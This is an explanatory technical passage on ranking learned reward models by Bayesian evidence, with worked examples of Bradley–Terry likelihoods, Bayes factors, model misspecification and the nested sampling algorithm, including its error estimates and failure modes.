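# Comparing learned reward models by nested-sampling evidence when every candidate may be wrong

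## What does it mean to compare reward models by their evidence?

Bayesian model comparison ranks statistical models by their evidence, or marginal likelihood. This is the probability a model assigns to the observed data, averaged over all the settings its parameters could have before fitting. Most models have no formula for the evidence, so people estimate it by random sampling, and nested sampling is one way to do this. The same procedure can rank reward models, which are learned functions that score outcomes or answers. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices or behaviour, then train an AI system to produce whatever scores well.

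The best-known use of learned reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from many of these judgments to give any answer a single score, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the reward model as a proxy objective. It replaces the environment that supplies rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, but developers have to learn it from people's judgments. A reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a score.

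Value functions and world models are closely related to reward models. A value function gives the total future reward expected from a state or an action. In chess, a reward function might give 1 for checkmate and 0 for everything else, while the value function already gives a high number to a position three moves from mate. A world model predicts what an environment will do next, given an action. It does not specify which outcomes are good, and anyone can check its predictions against what the environment does.

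### The missing true reward

Reward models mostly lack such a check. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) write in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that true rewards are rarely available, and that in RLHF the learned model stands in for a reward that researchers only assume governs human preferences. Developers therefore rely on ranking accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Shang and colleagues attribute its popularity largely to convenience, since it requires annotators' labels but not the true reward.

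One can also judge a reward model by training a system on it and looking at what the system does. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is circular, because human approval both trains the reward model and grades the result, so failures of training and failures of evaluation will tend to coincide. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe a second difficulty in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. When the trained system behaves badly, the reward may not match what people want, or the optimiser may have failed to maximise a good reward, and the test does not show which. They instead propose EPIC, which directly measures the distance between two reward functions. To measure accuracy with EPIC, though, one of the two has to be the true reward. That works for benchmarks, but people turn to reward learning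 precisely where nobody can write the reward down, as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) observes.

Laboratory studies can avoid this problem. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught subjects a known reward function, collected their preferences, and measured how probable those preferences were under different assumed choice rules. To set the scale of the reward, it tried a predefined list of multipliers and kept the one with the highest likelihood. An evidence calculation would have averaged the likelihood over the multipliers instead. Outside such experiments, researchers have only people's choices, and the evidence is appealing because it can be computed without any other data from those people.

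### From rewards to predicted choices

Predicting an annotator's choices from a reward function requires a choice model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's reward function produces their choices, including their errors. Without one, a score of 2.3 points for an answer doesn't imply which button the annotator will press.

For pairwise preferences the standard choice model is the Bradley–Terry model:

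$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from random utility theory, which comes from economics. The theory assumes that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, then the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. If the choices are independent given the rewards, the likelihood of the dataset is the product of these probabilities over all the comparisons.

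Demonstrations need a rule for choosing among many options. The usual one treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose with probability proportional to the exponential of scaled value. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, somewhat simplified, the probability of choosing $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ is

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

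The coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. If a driver has three routes home with rewards 2, 1 and 0, they take the best route 67% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$, and they choose at random at $\beta = 0$. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so Jeon and colleagues can treat comparisons and demonstrations as one kind of data with different sets of options.

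When a demonstration has many steps, the exponent usually contains a value instead of an immediate reward. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use $Q^*(s,a)$, the discounted total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and multiply the resulting probabilities over every step the expert took. This likelihood takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward function may require solving the whole planning problem again, and a sampling method may have to try thousands of candidates.

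Both rules also depend on assumptions unrelated to what people value. In a demonstration, nobody observes the options the person chose from. For example, a driver who didn't take the third route may not have known about it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a mistaken guess about the options can damage the inferred reward, and Zeng and colleagues list the need for a complete set of options as a limitation of the approach.

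### Prior, evidence and Bayes factor

Write $D$ for the data and $\theta$ for the parameters of a model $M$, for instance the weights in a reward function. The prior $\pi(\theta \mid M)$ is the probability distribution over those parameters before anyone sees the data. The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

$$Z = p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\, \pi(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

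The Bayes factor for Model 1 against Model 0 is the ratio of their evidences, $B_{10} = Z_1 / Z_0$. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, still a standard reference on the subject, give its meaning in one line: posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times prior odds. With several models on the list, the posterior probability of model $M_k$ is

$$P(M_k \mid D) = \frac{Z_k\, P(M_k)}{\sum_j Z_j\, P(M_j)}$$

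The denominator sums over only the listed models, so their probabilities add up to one however bad those models are.

The evidence $Z$ is defined only for a family of reward functions combined with a choice model and a prior. If the Boltzmann rule misdescribes the mistakes people make, a family that contains the right reward could have lower evidence than one that doesn't but happens to compensate for the error.

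MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, distinguishes two levels of inference. The first assumes a model and infers its parameters. The evidence is a constant at this level, so people commonly ignore it. The second level compares models, and the evidence matters only there. Reward learning has mostly stayed at the first level. Full Bayesian updating over rewards is often intractable, as Jeon and colleagues note, and much of the work with neural networks computes only the single reward function that maximises the likelihood.

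### Twenty comparisons

In a small example, annotators compare a long answer with a short one 20 times and choose the long one 15 times.

Model 0 represents indifference by giving both answers the same reward. Each answer is therefore chosen with probability 1/2, and the observed sequence has probability $2^{-20}$, about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The model has no parameters to average over, so this probability is its evidence.

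Model 1 has a single reward weight $w$: a long answer earns $w$ and a short one earns nothing. Under Bradley–Terry, annotators choose the long answer with probability $p = \sigma(w)$. Let the prior on $w$ be the standard logistic distribution, whose density is $\sigma(w)(1-\sigma(w))$. That density is exactly the derivative of $\sigma(w)$, so the prior on $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the integral has an exact answer:

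$$Z_1 = \int_0^1 p^{15}(1-p)^5\, dp = \frac{15!\,5!}{21!} = \frac{1}{21 \times 15{,}504} \approx 3.07 \times 10^{-6}$$

The Bayes factor is about 3.2 in favour of Model 1. Someone who began with even odds should now give Model 1 a probability of 76%, if those two models are the only possibilities.

Comparing the models by best fit alone would have favored Model 1 more strongly. At its best setting, $p = 0.75$ or $w \approx 1.10$, Model 1 gives the data a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly 14 times that of the coin toss. Averaging over the prior reduces this advantage to 3.2, because much of the prior sits on settings that predicted these choices badly. At $p = 0.3$, for example, the data are about 400 times less probable than under Model 0. MacKay calls the ratio of evidence to best-fit likelihood the Occam factor, and shows that for a parameter with a flat prior it is roughly the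 width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. Here it is 0.24, which means the data narrowed the plausible range of $p$ to around a quarter of its original width, and averaging over the full range lowered Model 1's evidence to about a quarter of its best-fit likelihood.

The same penalty appears in the probabilities each model assigns to the possible data, which must sum to 1. Model 1 assigns 4.8% to each of the 21 possible counts of long answers, from 0 to 20. Model 0 assigns 74% to the counts from 8 to 12 and only 1.5% to a count of 15, and 4.8 divided by 1.5 is the Bayes factor again. If the annotators had chosen the long answer 10 times, the evidence would have favored Model 0 by a factor of 3.7, even though Model 1 contains indifference as the special case $w = 0$ and would have fitted those data equally well.

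MacKay gives a more extreme example, the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" and a certain cubic formula with fractional coefficients both fit the sequence exactly. But under the priors he picks, cubic formulas could have produced so many other sequences that the odds favour arithmetic progressions by about forty million to one.

The complexity penalty in the evidence depends on how widely the prior spreads a model's predictions, not on the number of parameters as such. A model with many parameters incurs very little penalty if its predictions are much the same across the prior.

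### How large is 3.2?

Kass and Raftery offer verbal grades for the size of a Bayes factor, adapted from an older scale by the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys.

| Bayes factor | Twice its natural logarithm | Evidence against the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3 to 20 | 2 to 6 | Positive |
| 20 to 150 | 6 to 10 | Strong |
| Over 150 | Over 10 | Very strong |

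The preference for long answers barely qualifies as "positive". It also barely qualifies as "substantial" on Jeffreys's scale, where the first boundary is the square root of 10, about 3.16. Neither label should matter much, because if one annotator had chosen differently, the Bayes factor would have been 1.3 (for a count of 14) or 10.3 (for a count of 16).

Kass and Raftery present the grades as a rough description of scientific standards, not a calibration, since betting odds already give probability a meaningful scale. They add that the thresholds can change with context, and cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should not settle a criminal case unless the odds of guilt reach 1,000 to 1, whereas Jeffreys called 100 decisive. The grades also don't show whether a model is good, because a Bayes factor is a ratio and can strongly favor a poor model over a worse one.

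### When no model on the list is right

A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, assumes that the likelihood in a real analysis almost never matches that process exactly.

Suppose that annotators prefer the long answer 90% of the time when the question is technical and 60% of the time when it is casual, and that the two kinds of question are equally common. The overall rate is 75%, as in the example. Model 1 has no term for the kind of question, so no value of $w$ can reproduce both rates, and the model is misspecified. Some values are still better than others. The usual measure of how far off they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average loss in log probability from predicting with a distribution $p$ when the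 true one is $g$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p) = \sum_y g(y) \ln \frac{g(y)}{p(y)}$$

The best-fitting parameter is the one that makes this smallest. For Model 1 it is again the $w$ that gives 75%, with an average loss of 0.063 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Model 0's average loss is 0.194 nats, so Model 1 is the less wrong of the two. If the annotators chose the long answer in 75 of 100 comparisons, the Bayes factor would rise to about 52,000, far into the "very strong" range, but Model 1 would still be wrong about both technical and casual questions. Jewson notes that the prior's influence on the fitted parameters fades as data accumulate, but that more data generally cannot fix a misspecified model.

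Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, use Bernardo and Smith's names for these situations. A comparison is M-closed if the true model is on the list, though nobody knows which one it is. It is M-open if the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down. It is M-complete if the analyst has a fuller model but works with simpler ones for convenience. Yao and colleagues consider weighting by posterior probability appropriate in the M-closed case. In the other two cases, with enough data, this method puts all the weight on whichever listed model is closest to the truth in KL divergence.

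Comparisons of reward models are nearly always M-open, because a true candidate would have to describe fully how annotators read, tire and misjudge, as well as what they value. The 76% for Model 1, read literally, is therefore misleading, since it assumes that one of the candidates is true. Kass and Raftery give another reading that doesn't need this assumption. The logarithm of the evidence is the sum of the log probabilities a model gives to each observation in turn, after learning from the earlier ones. Model 1 starts at 50% and updates its forecast after every choice. Over the 20 comparisons it scores −12.7, against −13.9 for the coin toss, so it forecast these choices better, whatever else is wrong with it. The difference, 1.17, is the natural logarithm of 3.2, the ratio of the two models' evidences.

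Four questions remain before deciding whether to use the reward model. The first is whether the computed value is correct. The integral above has an exact solution, but for most reward models there is none, and Kass and Raftery warn that simply averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior gives an estimate dominated by a few large values. The second is how much the result depends on the prior. The logistic prior on $w$ was chosen for convenience, and a different one would have given a different Bayes factor. The third is whether the data can distinguish the candidates at all. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons will separate two rewards that differ only by a constant. The fourth is whether the candidate that predicts best is the one to use. MacKay separates inference from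 decision and cautions against reading a comparison of models as a choice between them. A developer who trained a language model on $w \approx 1.10$ would be rewarding it for length, but 15 choices out of 20 do not establish that the annotators wanted longer answers every time.

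## How does nested sampling calculate the evidence?

Averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior works for the 20 comparisons of long and short answers, where over a third of the prior predicts the choices tolerably well. But Robert and Wraith (2018), in *Computational methods for Bayesian model choice*, describe this method as usually inefficient, and it stops working when the data are more informative. Suppose a reward model has a few dozen weights, and a few thousand comparisons leave nearly all its posterior probability in a fraction $e^{-50}$ of the prior, or about 2 parts in $10^{22}$. No feasible number of random draws would land there. A grid over the parameters is no better, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Ashton, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nested Sampling for physical scientists*. Ten values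 for each of 20 weights already make $10^{20}$ cells.

John Skilling introduced nested sampling in 2004 to reach such small regions gradually. The method draws a set of points, called live points, from the whole prior. It repeatedly replaces the point with the lowest likelihood with one of higher likelihood, and estimates how much of the prior has a higher likelihood than the discarded point. Skilling (2006) gives the standard derivation in *Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation*. Martino and Llorente (2026) revisit the derivation in *Nested Sampling* and critically examine its approximations.

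### One dimension instead of many

Skilling begins with a four-by-four grid of parameter settings, each cell holding 1/16 of the prior. The evidence is the sum of the 16 likelihoods divided by 16, which is 15 in his example. The order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so he sorts the cells from highest likelihood to lowest (30, 26, 24, 23 and so on down to 0). This turns the two-dimensional grid into a one-dimensional descending staircase of total width 1, and the evidence is the area under it.

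For continuous parameters, the position along the staircase is the prior mass $X$, the share of the prior whose likelihood exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

$$X(\lambda) = \int_{L(\theta) > \lambda} \pi(\theta)\, d\theta$$

In the running example the prior on $p$ is uniform, so $X$ is the width of an interval. Every $p$ between 0.530 and 0.906 gives the data a probability above $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$, so the prior mass $X$ at that threshold is 0.376.

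Martino and Llorente get from the original integral to a one-dimensional one by writing the likelihood $L(\theta)$ as the length of the interval from 0 to $L(\theta)$ and then swapping the order of integration:

$$Z = \int \pi(\theta) \left[\int_0^{L(\theta)} d\lambda\right] d\theta = \int_0^\infty X(\lambda)\, d\lambda = \int_0^1 L(X)\, dX$$

Here $L(X)$ is the inverse function, which gives the likelihood threshold with a fraction $X$ of the prior mass above it. The last two integrals compute the same area, the first using horizontal strips and the second using vertical ones.

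The problem is still hard, because calculating $X$ exactly would require knowing the whole region of parameter space where the likelihood exceeds a threshold, and nobody knows that region for a real model. Skilling realized that $X$ can be estimated from likelihood ranks alone.

### Why the prior mass shrinks at a known rate

For a random draw from the prior, $X$ is the share of the prior that has a higher likelihood. This is the draw's rank in the full sorted list, expressed as a fraction. A random draw is as likely to fall in the best tenth of the list as in any other tenth, so its $X$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This holds for any number of parameters and any shape of likelihood, as long as ties have probability zero. Skilling breaks ties by giving each point a random label. If the draw must exceed a likelihood threshold with prior mass $X^*$ above it, the same argument makes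 its $X$ uniform between 0 and $X^*$.

With $N$ live points there are $N$ such uniform numbers, and the worst point has the largest. Let $t$ be the ratio of its prior mass to $X^*$. All $N$ numbers lie below $t X^*$ with probability $t^N$, which gives

$$P(t) = N t^{N-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\ln t] = -\frac{1}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}[\ln t] = \frac{1}{N}$$

Removing the worst point therefore multiplies the remaining prior mass by about $e^{-1/N}$, so after $i$ removals $X_i \approx e^{-i/N}$. With $N = 100$ live points, each removal reduces the remaining mass by about 1%.

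Martino and Llorente find the need for the exponential obscure, since the average of $t$ is exactly $N/(N+1)$. In *Nested sampling methods*, a survey of the field, Buchner (2023) reports Skilling's answer that people read Bayes factors on a logarithmic scale, so the logarithm of $Z$ is the quantity to estimate without bias. The choice makes little practical difference. With four live points the two factors are 0.80 and 0.78, and with 100 they differ only in the fifth decimal place.

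### The algorithm

1. Draw $N$ parameter settings from the prior and calculate the likelihood of each. Set $Z = 0$ and $X_0 = 1$.
2. Find the live point with the lowest likelihood, record that likelihood as $L_i$, and remove the point.
3. Set $X_i = e^{-i/N}$ and add $L_i\,(X_{i-1} - X_i)$ to $Z$.
4. Draw a replacement from the prior, accepting only a setting whose likelihood exceeds $L_i$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until what is left could hardly change $Z$.
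6. Add the average likelihood of the final live points, multiplied by the last $X_i$.

Each round needs only one new point, because the $N-1$ remaining points are already random draws from the part of the prior where the likelihood is above the new threshold.

Suppose four live points for the running example start at $p$ = 0.15, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.88. The first three rounds might go as follows. This example is simple enough that we can calculate the true prior mass, so it appears alongside the estimate.

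| Round | $p$ removed | Its likelihood | Estimated $X$ | True $X$ | Added to $Z$ | Replacement $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | $1.9 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.779 | 0.847 | $4.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.42 | $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.607 | 0.530 | $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.53 | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.472 | 0.376 | $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.72 |

The live points now sit at 0.66, 0.72, 0.79 and 0.88, with an average likelihood of $9.2 \times 10^{-6}$. Stopping here would add that average times 0.472, bringing the total to $4.6 \times 10^{-6}$. Its logarithm is −12.29, while the exact value is −12.69. About half of the 0.41 error comes from the estimated masses, because the true masses would have given −12.49. The rest comes from having so few points.

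Ashton and colleagues show that removing one point at a time is the most efficient schedule. Removing $r$ at once takes the same number of likelihood evaluations but makes the error about $\sqrt{r}$ times larger. Removing several at once can still be faster on graphics processors, because they can evaluate hundreds of likelihoods together. *Nested Slice Sampling* (Yallup, Kroupa and Handley, 2026) removes a batch of points in each round and searches for all the replacements in parallel. It treats the batch as a series of single removals, each leaving one fewer point in the set.

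### How large is the error?

The size of the error depends on how far the live points have to travel from the prior to the posterior. The information $H$ measures this distance:

$$H = \int p(\theta \mid D)\, \ln \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{\pi(\theta)}\, d\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}[\ln L] - \ln Z$$

In the running example, the log likelihood averages −11.72 over the posterior, so $H$ is about 0.98 nats. Most of the posterior occupies roughly $e^{-H}$ of the prior, here 38%.

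Each removal lowers $\ln X$ by $1/N$ on average, so the live points need about $NH$ removals to reach the posterior. That count is random, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{NH}$. Since each removal is worth $1/N$, the value of $\ln X$ on arrival is uncertain by $\sqrt{NH}/N$. A mistake in $\ln X$ at that point stretches or squeezes all the later intervals by the same factor, and those intervals supply most of $Z$. The error therefore passes straight into the result:

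$$\Delta \ln Z \approx \sqrt{\frac{H}{N}}$$

For four live points this gives 0.49, so the error of 0.41 in the worked example is unsurprising. With 100 live points it is about 0.10, so the Bayes factor of 3.2 against the coin toss would have an error range of 2.9 to 3.6. For a model with $H = 50$ and 500 live points, the error is about 0.32 and the run takes roughly 25,000 iterations to reach the posterior. When two such models are compared, their independent errors combine to about 0.45 in the log Bayes factor, so if the calculated Bayes factor is 3.2, the true value could easily be 2 or 5. Halving the error takes four times as many live points and iterations. Several smaller runs work as well as one large one, because sorting their discarded points into a single list produces a valid run with the combined number of live points, as Skilling shows.

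In a ten-parameter example from Skilling, nearly all of the error in $\ln Z$ comes from estimating the prior mass assigned to each point. The true $\ln Z$ is −37.81 and $H$ is 32.8. With a single live point and 79 steps, the standard estimates of the prior mass give −43.6 ± 5.9. The true masses can be calculated for this problem, and using them with the same points gives −37.60.

Skilling therefore prefers to estimate the uncertainty by random sampling rather than with the square-root formula. Since the distribution of $t$ is known, a program can draw a complete set of shrinkage factors at random, recalculate $Z$, and repeat this a few dozen times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty in $Z$, and the procedure needs no further likelihood evaluations. Ashton and colleagues also prefer this method, warning that $\sqrt{H/N}$ can be unreliable. *Nested sampling statistical errors* (2022)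 compares Skilling's formula with a later one by Keeton. Both agree with simulations on well-behaved problems, but on pathological ones their results can differ by any amount, and Keeton's stay closer to the simulations. In some cases the uncertainty grows without limit as the run continues.

*Properties of Nested Sampling* (2008) proves a central limit theorem showing that the error becomes Gaussian and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the computational effort. *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (2014) proves that an idealised version with slightly different weights and infinitely many iterations is unbiased, and that its variance is always lower than that of plain averaging over the prior. These error estimates all assume that every replacement is a true random draw from the prior above the threshold. Real programs only approximate such draws, and when the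 approximation is poor, the reported error can be far too small.

### When to stop

The amounts added to $Z$ usually rise at first, because the likelihood grows faster than the intervals shrink. They peak near $X = e^{-H}$ and then die away. A run has to get past the peak, and Skilling's main test for this compares what could still be missing with what has already accumulated:

$$L_{\max}\, X_i < f\, Z$$

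Here $L_{\max}$ is the highest likelihood among the live points and $f$ is a small fraction. Martino and Llorente give 0.01 as an example, and Buchner gives 0.001. At 0.01, the running example needs about 25 removals with four live points, or about 600 with 100 live points, so the worked example stopped much too soon by this standard. Skilling's sample program instead stops after $2NH$ removals. Martino and Llorente warn against stopping just because the estimate has levelled off, since a narrow peak may be found late.

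None of these tests is a guarantee, because a tiny region of enormous likelihood could always lie further in. Skilling says that sampling cannot rule this out; only a mathematical upper limit on the likelihood can.

Choice data do have such a limit, because the probability of a set of choices can't exceed 1. In the running example with 100 live points, replacing $L_{\max}$ with 1 would raise the number of removals from about 600 to about 1,730, which is manageable. For thousands of comparisons, the limit is far too loose. If $\ln Z$ were −2,000, the run would have to continue for more than $2{,}000N$ removals, when $50N$ might have been enough to reach the posterior. In practice, whoever stops a large run has to judge that the likelihood has no hidden spike.

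### Finding a better point

Most of the algorithm's computation happens in step 4. The safest method is to draw from the prior until a setting beats the threshold. Each draw succeeds with probability exactly $X$, so the third replacement in the running example would take two or three attempts. At $X = e^{-50}$ it would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and nested sampling would have no advantage over the plain average.

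Skilling expected that exploring the region above a threshold would be about as hard as exploring the posterior. Martino and Llorente think it can be harder in principle, because finding the edges of the region would mean inverting the likelihood function, but they accept that existing programs seem to have solved the problem in practice.

One family of solutions keeps the draw-and-reject method but draws from a smaller area. The live points show roughly where the good settings are, so the program wraps an ellipsoid around them, enlarges it, and draws from inside. Too little enlargement cuts off legitimate settings, and too much wastes draws. MultiNest, a widely used program, fits several ellipsoids when the live points form separate clusters. Another, MLFriends, puts an ellipsoid around every live point. It sets their size by hiding some of the points and checking that the ellipsoids around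 the rest would cover them. Buchner finds that ellipsoids work best below about 30 parameters, and his formula for the computation required suggests using at least $7d^2$ live points for $d$ parameters. A reward function with 20 weights would therefore need at least 2,800.

Markov chain methods can sample the region without an estimate of its shape. They copy a randomly chosen surviving point and move the copy around until its position no longer depends on where it started, rejecting every move that would take it below the threshold. The simplest version takes small random steps. Slice sampling draws a line through the current point, marks two distant bounds on it, and picks a random position between them. If that position fails the threshold, the bound on that side of the current point moves in to it and the program picks again. The bounds close in on the acceptable stretch automatically,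 so the user doesn't have to tune a step size. Classic slice sampling works through the parameter axes in turn, while the hit-and-run version chooses a new random direction each time.

Other Markov chain methods move a point in straight lines and bounce it off the boundary, using the gradient of the likelihood to find the angle. Gradients are easy to obtain for a neural reward model, but in tests that Yallup and colleagues ran across a range of dimensions, several bouncing methods drifted away from the correct answer as the number of parameters grew, while slice-based ones stayed accurate. They built their own program on hit-and-run slice sampling, and *High-Dimensional Bayesian Model Comparison in Cosmology with GPU-accelerated Nested Sampling* (2025) uses that program to compare cosmological models. *Nested Sampling with Slice-within-Gibbs* (2026) adapts slice sampling to hierarchical models,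 in which each group in the data has its own parameters. A reward model with separate weights for each annotator would have this structure.

*A Cross-Domain Simulator and Benchmark for Uncertainty Quantification in Global 21-cm Inference* (2026), another cosmology project, illustrates the scale of a current run. For 37 parameters, it uses 925 live points and replaces 185 of them at a time, with 296 slice steps for each replacement. It stops when the live points hold less than about 5% of the accumulated evidence. If $H$ were 50, reaching the posterior at these settings would take about 14 million slice steps, each requiring at least one likelihood evaluation. That is feasible when a graphics processor can evaluate the likelihood in bulk. It would be infeasible if evaluating the likelihood of demonstrations required solving a planning problem from scratch each time.

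The computation required also grows steeply with the number of parameters, $d$. In a simple example from *Properties of Nested Sampling*, the variance grows in proportion to $d$, and the total computation needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to $d^3$. Buchner therefore considers the method less attractive for models with many thousands of parameters, although he notes that researchers have used it to fit small neural networks. Nested sampling is practical for a reward function with a few dozen weights on fixed features, but not for the full set of weights in a language model.

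### Sharp transitions

Tempering, also called annealing, is the main alternative way of moving gradually from prior to posterior. It raises the likelihood to a power $s$ and increases $s$ from 0, which leaves only the prior, to 1, which gives the posterior. The evidence then follows from the average log likelihood along the way:

$$\ln Z = \int_0^1 \langle \ln L \rangle_s \, ds$$

where the brackets denote an average over the distribution proportional to $\pi L^s$.

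This works if the samples move smoothly into regions of higher likelihood as $s$ increases. Skilling shows that they do so only if the graph of $\ln L$ against $\ln X$ is concave, meaning that it flattens steadily as $X$ shrinks. If part of the graph is convex, there are two separate regions where the samples could concentrate, a large one with moderate likelihood and a small one with very high likelihood. At some value of $s$, most of the probability shifts abruptly from the large region to the small one, much as steam condenses to water. The samples are still spread over the large region at that point and can reach the small one only by luck.

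His example has 20 parameters and a single-peaked likelihood, with a narrow spike at the centre of a broad plateau. The spike accounts for 100 of the total evidence of 101. Tempering would need about a billion trials to find it. Nested sampling needs about 1,600 steps with 16 live points, because it uses only the ranking of the likelihoods. It cuts the prior mass by the same factor each round, whether the likelihood rises slowly or by orders of magnitude. Replacing $L$ with any increasing function of $L$ would leave the sequence of points unchanged.

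In a larger example, each of 1,000 atoms in a row is in one of two states, and the likelihood is higher when identical atoms form long runs. The ordered arrangements outweigh the disordered ones by a factor of $e^{300}$, but they occupy so little of the prior that Skilling's tempered simulation failed to find them in a trillion trial moves. Nested sampling reached them in about $700N$ steps.

Skilling describes an instrument that either measures a quantity very precisely or, with a probability of 1%, fails and returns a random number. The likelihood is a tall spike plus a low, flat term for the failure. Tempering tends to miss the spike and puts the evidence at 0.01 when it is really about 1. Something similar could happen with preference data, because a choice model that allows for a whole batch of labels being random clicks has a likelihood of the same form.

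But nested sampling failed too when Skilling moved the spike away from the centre of the plateau. As the threshold rises, the region above it splits in two. At the moment of the split, the plateau's region is $e^{35}$ times larger than the spike's, so all the live points will almost certainly be in the plateau's region. Nested sampling can follow a peak inside a peak, but it finds a separate peak only if some live points are already near it. Separate regions of moderate size are less of a problem. In Yallup and colleagues' experiments, nested sampling was especially robust on targets with several peaks, where tempered methods could perform poorly.

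### Posterior samples from the same run

The discarded points also describe the posterior. Each one stands for an interval of prior mass $w_i = X_{i-1} - X_i$, so its share of the posterior is

$$p_i = \frac{w_i L_i}{Z}$$

The final live points share the remaining mass equally. In the worked example, these weights give an average $p$ of 0.73, compared with the exact posterior mean of 0.727. Three rounds with four points were enough for a good estimate of the parameter, even though the estimate of $Z$ was 50% too high.

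The same list of points gives the posterior at any temperature, because the recorded likelihoods and prior masses don't depend on $s$. Replacing $L_i$ with $L_i^s$ in the weights gives the new posterior, and the sum of $w_i L_i^s$ gives the matching evidence. Setting $s = 1/2$ treats the 20 comparisons as if they carried the information of only 10. Some proposals for handling misspecified models down-weight the likelihood in this way, and after one nested sampling run a researcher can try many values of $s$ without evaluating the likelihood again. Values above 1 shift the weight towards the best-fitting settings, so they are reliable only if the run went far enough into the high-likelihood region.

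Someone who wants only the posterior may still do better with an ordinary Markov chain. Nested sampling has to move through the whole prior at a fixed rate, and Martino and Llorente point out that the early points get almost no weight.

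## When is the calculated evidence numerically wrong?

The error formula $\sqrt{H/N}$ covers only the randomness in how much prior mass each removal cuts off. Yallup and colleagues call this "geometric uncertainty", and use "mixing uncertainty" for errors from replacements that are not true random draws above the threshold. Adding live points reduces the geometric uncertainty but doesn't fix bad replacements.

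### Replacements that are not random draws

If a program draws replacements from an ellipsoid that is slightly too small, it never proposes settings near the edge of the allowed region, so the new points land too close to the peak. The true prior mass then shrinks faster than the factor of $e^{-1/N}$ per removal that the program uses. As a result, the program gives each likelihood too much weight, and the evidence comes out too high.

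In *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics*, Fowlie, Handley and Su (2020) measured such errors on problems with known evidence, including a narrow Gaussian likelihood in 50 dimensions with a true $\ln Z$ of 0. They ran MultiNest, which uses ellipsoids, and PolyChord, which uses slice sampling, 100 times at each setting with 1,000 live points.

| Setting | Average $\ln Z$ (true value 0) | Average reported error |
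|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoids enlarged tenfold | +2.08 | 0.52 |
| Ellipsoids not enlarged | +4.06 | 0.52 |
| 100 slice steps per replacement | −0.05 | 0.52 |
| 50 slice steps per replacement | −2.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 slice step per replacement | +69.74 | 3.05 |

The usual advice for MultiNest is to enlarge the ellipsoids about 3.3 times, so the first row uses a more cautious setting than normal. Its error would still multiply a Bayes factor by 8. The recommended 100 slice steps worked well, but 50 steps gave an error nearly five times the reported one, in the opposite direction from MultiNest's.

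A run can also miss a region of high likelihood, as in Skilling's example of a spike away from the centre of a plateau. If that region holds 90% of the evidence, $\ln Z$ comes out 2.3 too low. The error bar doesn't include this error, because the program calculates $H$ only from the points it found. Stopping too early also makes $\ln Z$ too low, because it leaves out part of the evidence.

### Plateaus and ranking accuracy

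Nested sampling estimates prior mass from ranks, so it can be inaccurate when many parameter settings have exactly the same likelihood. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is smooth and rarely produces such ties, but a likelihood based on ranking accuracy always does.

Suppose a developer assumes that annotators choose the higher-reward answer 75% of the time, however large the difference in reward. A reward model that ranks $k$ of 20 pairs correctly then has likelihood $0.75^k \times 0.25^{20-k}$. The likelihood can take only 21 values, no matter how many weights the model has, and all weight settings with the same $k$ form a plateau. In the running example, every positive $w$ ranks 15 pairs correctly and every negative $w$ ranks 5, so there are two plateaus, each holding half the prior.

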